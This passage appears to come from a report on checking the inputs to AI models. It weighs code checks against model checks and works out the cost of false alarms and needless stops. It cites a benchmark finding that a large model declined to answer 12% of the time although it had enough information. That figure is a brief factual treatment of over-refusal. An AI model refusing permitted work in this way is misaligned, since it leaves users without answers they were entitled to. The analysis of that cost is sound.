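Ordinary code follows fixed rules and doesn't guess, so it is preferable wherever the rules are clear.

| Step | What ordinary code can do | What needs a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Find undefined terms | Spot unusual strings that aren't in the glossary | Notice an ordinary word with a special local meaning |
| Look them up | Fetch the entry for an exact match | Choose between two listed meanings |
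| Attach dates | Copy them from a register | Work out an end date that nobody recorded |
| Flag expired items | Compare two dates | Decide whether an old rule still covers this case |
| Flag conflicts | Compare matching fields, such as two prices | Compare two passages of ordinary prose |
| Choose a reply | Apply a fixed rule | Judge whether the possible readings lead to different answers |

The code depends on records that people have to keep, such as a data dictionary or the end dates that greatly helped the larger models in the tests on superseded guidance. An assistant's memory program can do some of this work earlier by resolving conflicts when it stores a note.

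A model in the right-hand column has the same weakness as the model it is checking. It may read "PND" as "pending" and flag nothing. One safeguard is to run the code checks first and let the model add warnings but not remove them. A wrong guess by the model then can't hide a problem the code found, although there will be more false alarms.

*ConflictScore* (2026) used a language model to detect conflicting documents in 100 examples. The published rates correspond to 60 of 67 conflicts detected and one false alarm among the other 33 examples. Conflicts would be much rarer in most real collections. If 50 of 1,000 sets of documents contained a conflict, a model with the same rates would detect about 45 of them and raise about 29 false alarms, so roughly two in five of its warnings would be wrong.

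### The price of an error

Whether a check is worth running depends on how often it stops sound requests and how much harm an error does. In an invented example of 1,000 requests, 100 of them defective, the check catches 80 of the defective requests and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones.

useful stops: 0.80 × 100 = 80

needless stops: 0.10 × 900 = 90

More than half the stops are needless, but the check can still pay for itself. If each stop costs c in staff time and each error costs E, the check saves money when

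80 × E > 170 × c, which means E > 2.125 × c

If each stop costs $4, the check saves money only when an error costs more than $8.50. The next table compares the check with doing nothing and with having a person review every request at $4 each. It assumes that every defective request leads to an error unless it is stopped, and that a person always resolves the defect.

| Cost of one error | No check | Input check | Review of every request |
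|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $500 | $780 | $4,000 |
| $50 | $5,000 | $1,680 | $4,000 |
| $500 | $50,000 | $10,680 | $4,000 |

If each error costs $5, the company should accept the mistakes. At $50 per error, the check is the cheapest option. A full review becomes cheaper than the check once an error costs more than $166. At $500 per error, the 20 defective requests that the check misses cost more than a full review.

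The assumption that every defect leads to an error is too pessimistic, since models often answer correctly from insufficient context. If the model would have answered half the defective requests correctly anyway, the check would break even at a cost of $17 per error instead of $8.50. The share of defective requests matters even more. If only 10 in 1,000 were defective, the same check would make 8 useful stops and 99 needless ones, and it would pay for itself only if an error cost more than $53.50.

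The invented false-alarm rate of 10% is plausible for some checks. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that the large open model Qwen3-235B declined to answer 12% of the time when it had enough information. Detecting ambiguity is much harder. A check for ambiguity with the rates Su and Cardie measured for GPT-4o would stop 637 of the 1,000 requests, but only 80 of those stops would be useful. The check would break even if each error cost about $32.

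Stating an assumption can cost much less than stopping to ask, because the user only has to read it. If each stated assumption costs 40 cents of the user's time instead of $4, the original check breaks even at 85 cents per error. This holds only if users read the assumption and can tell when it is wrong.
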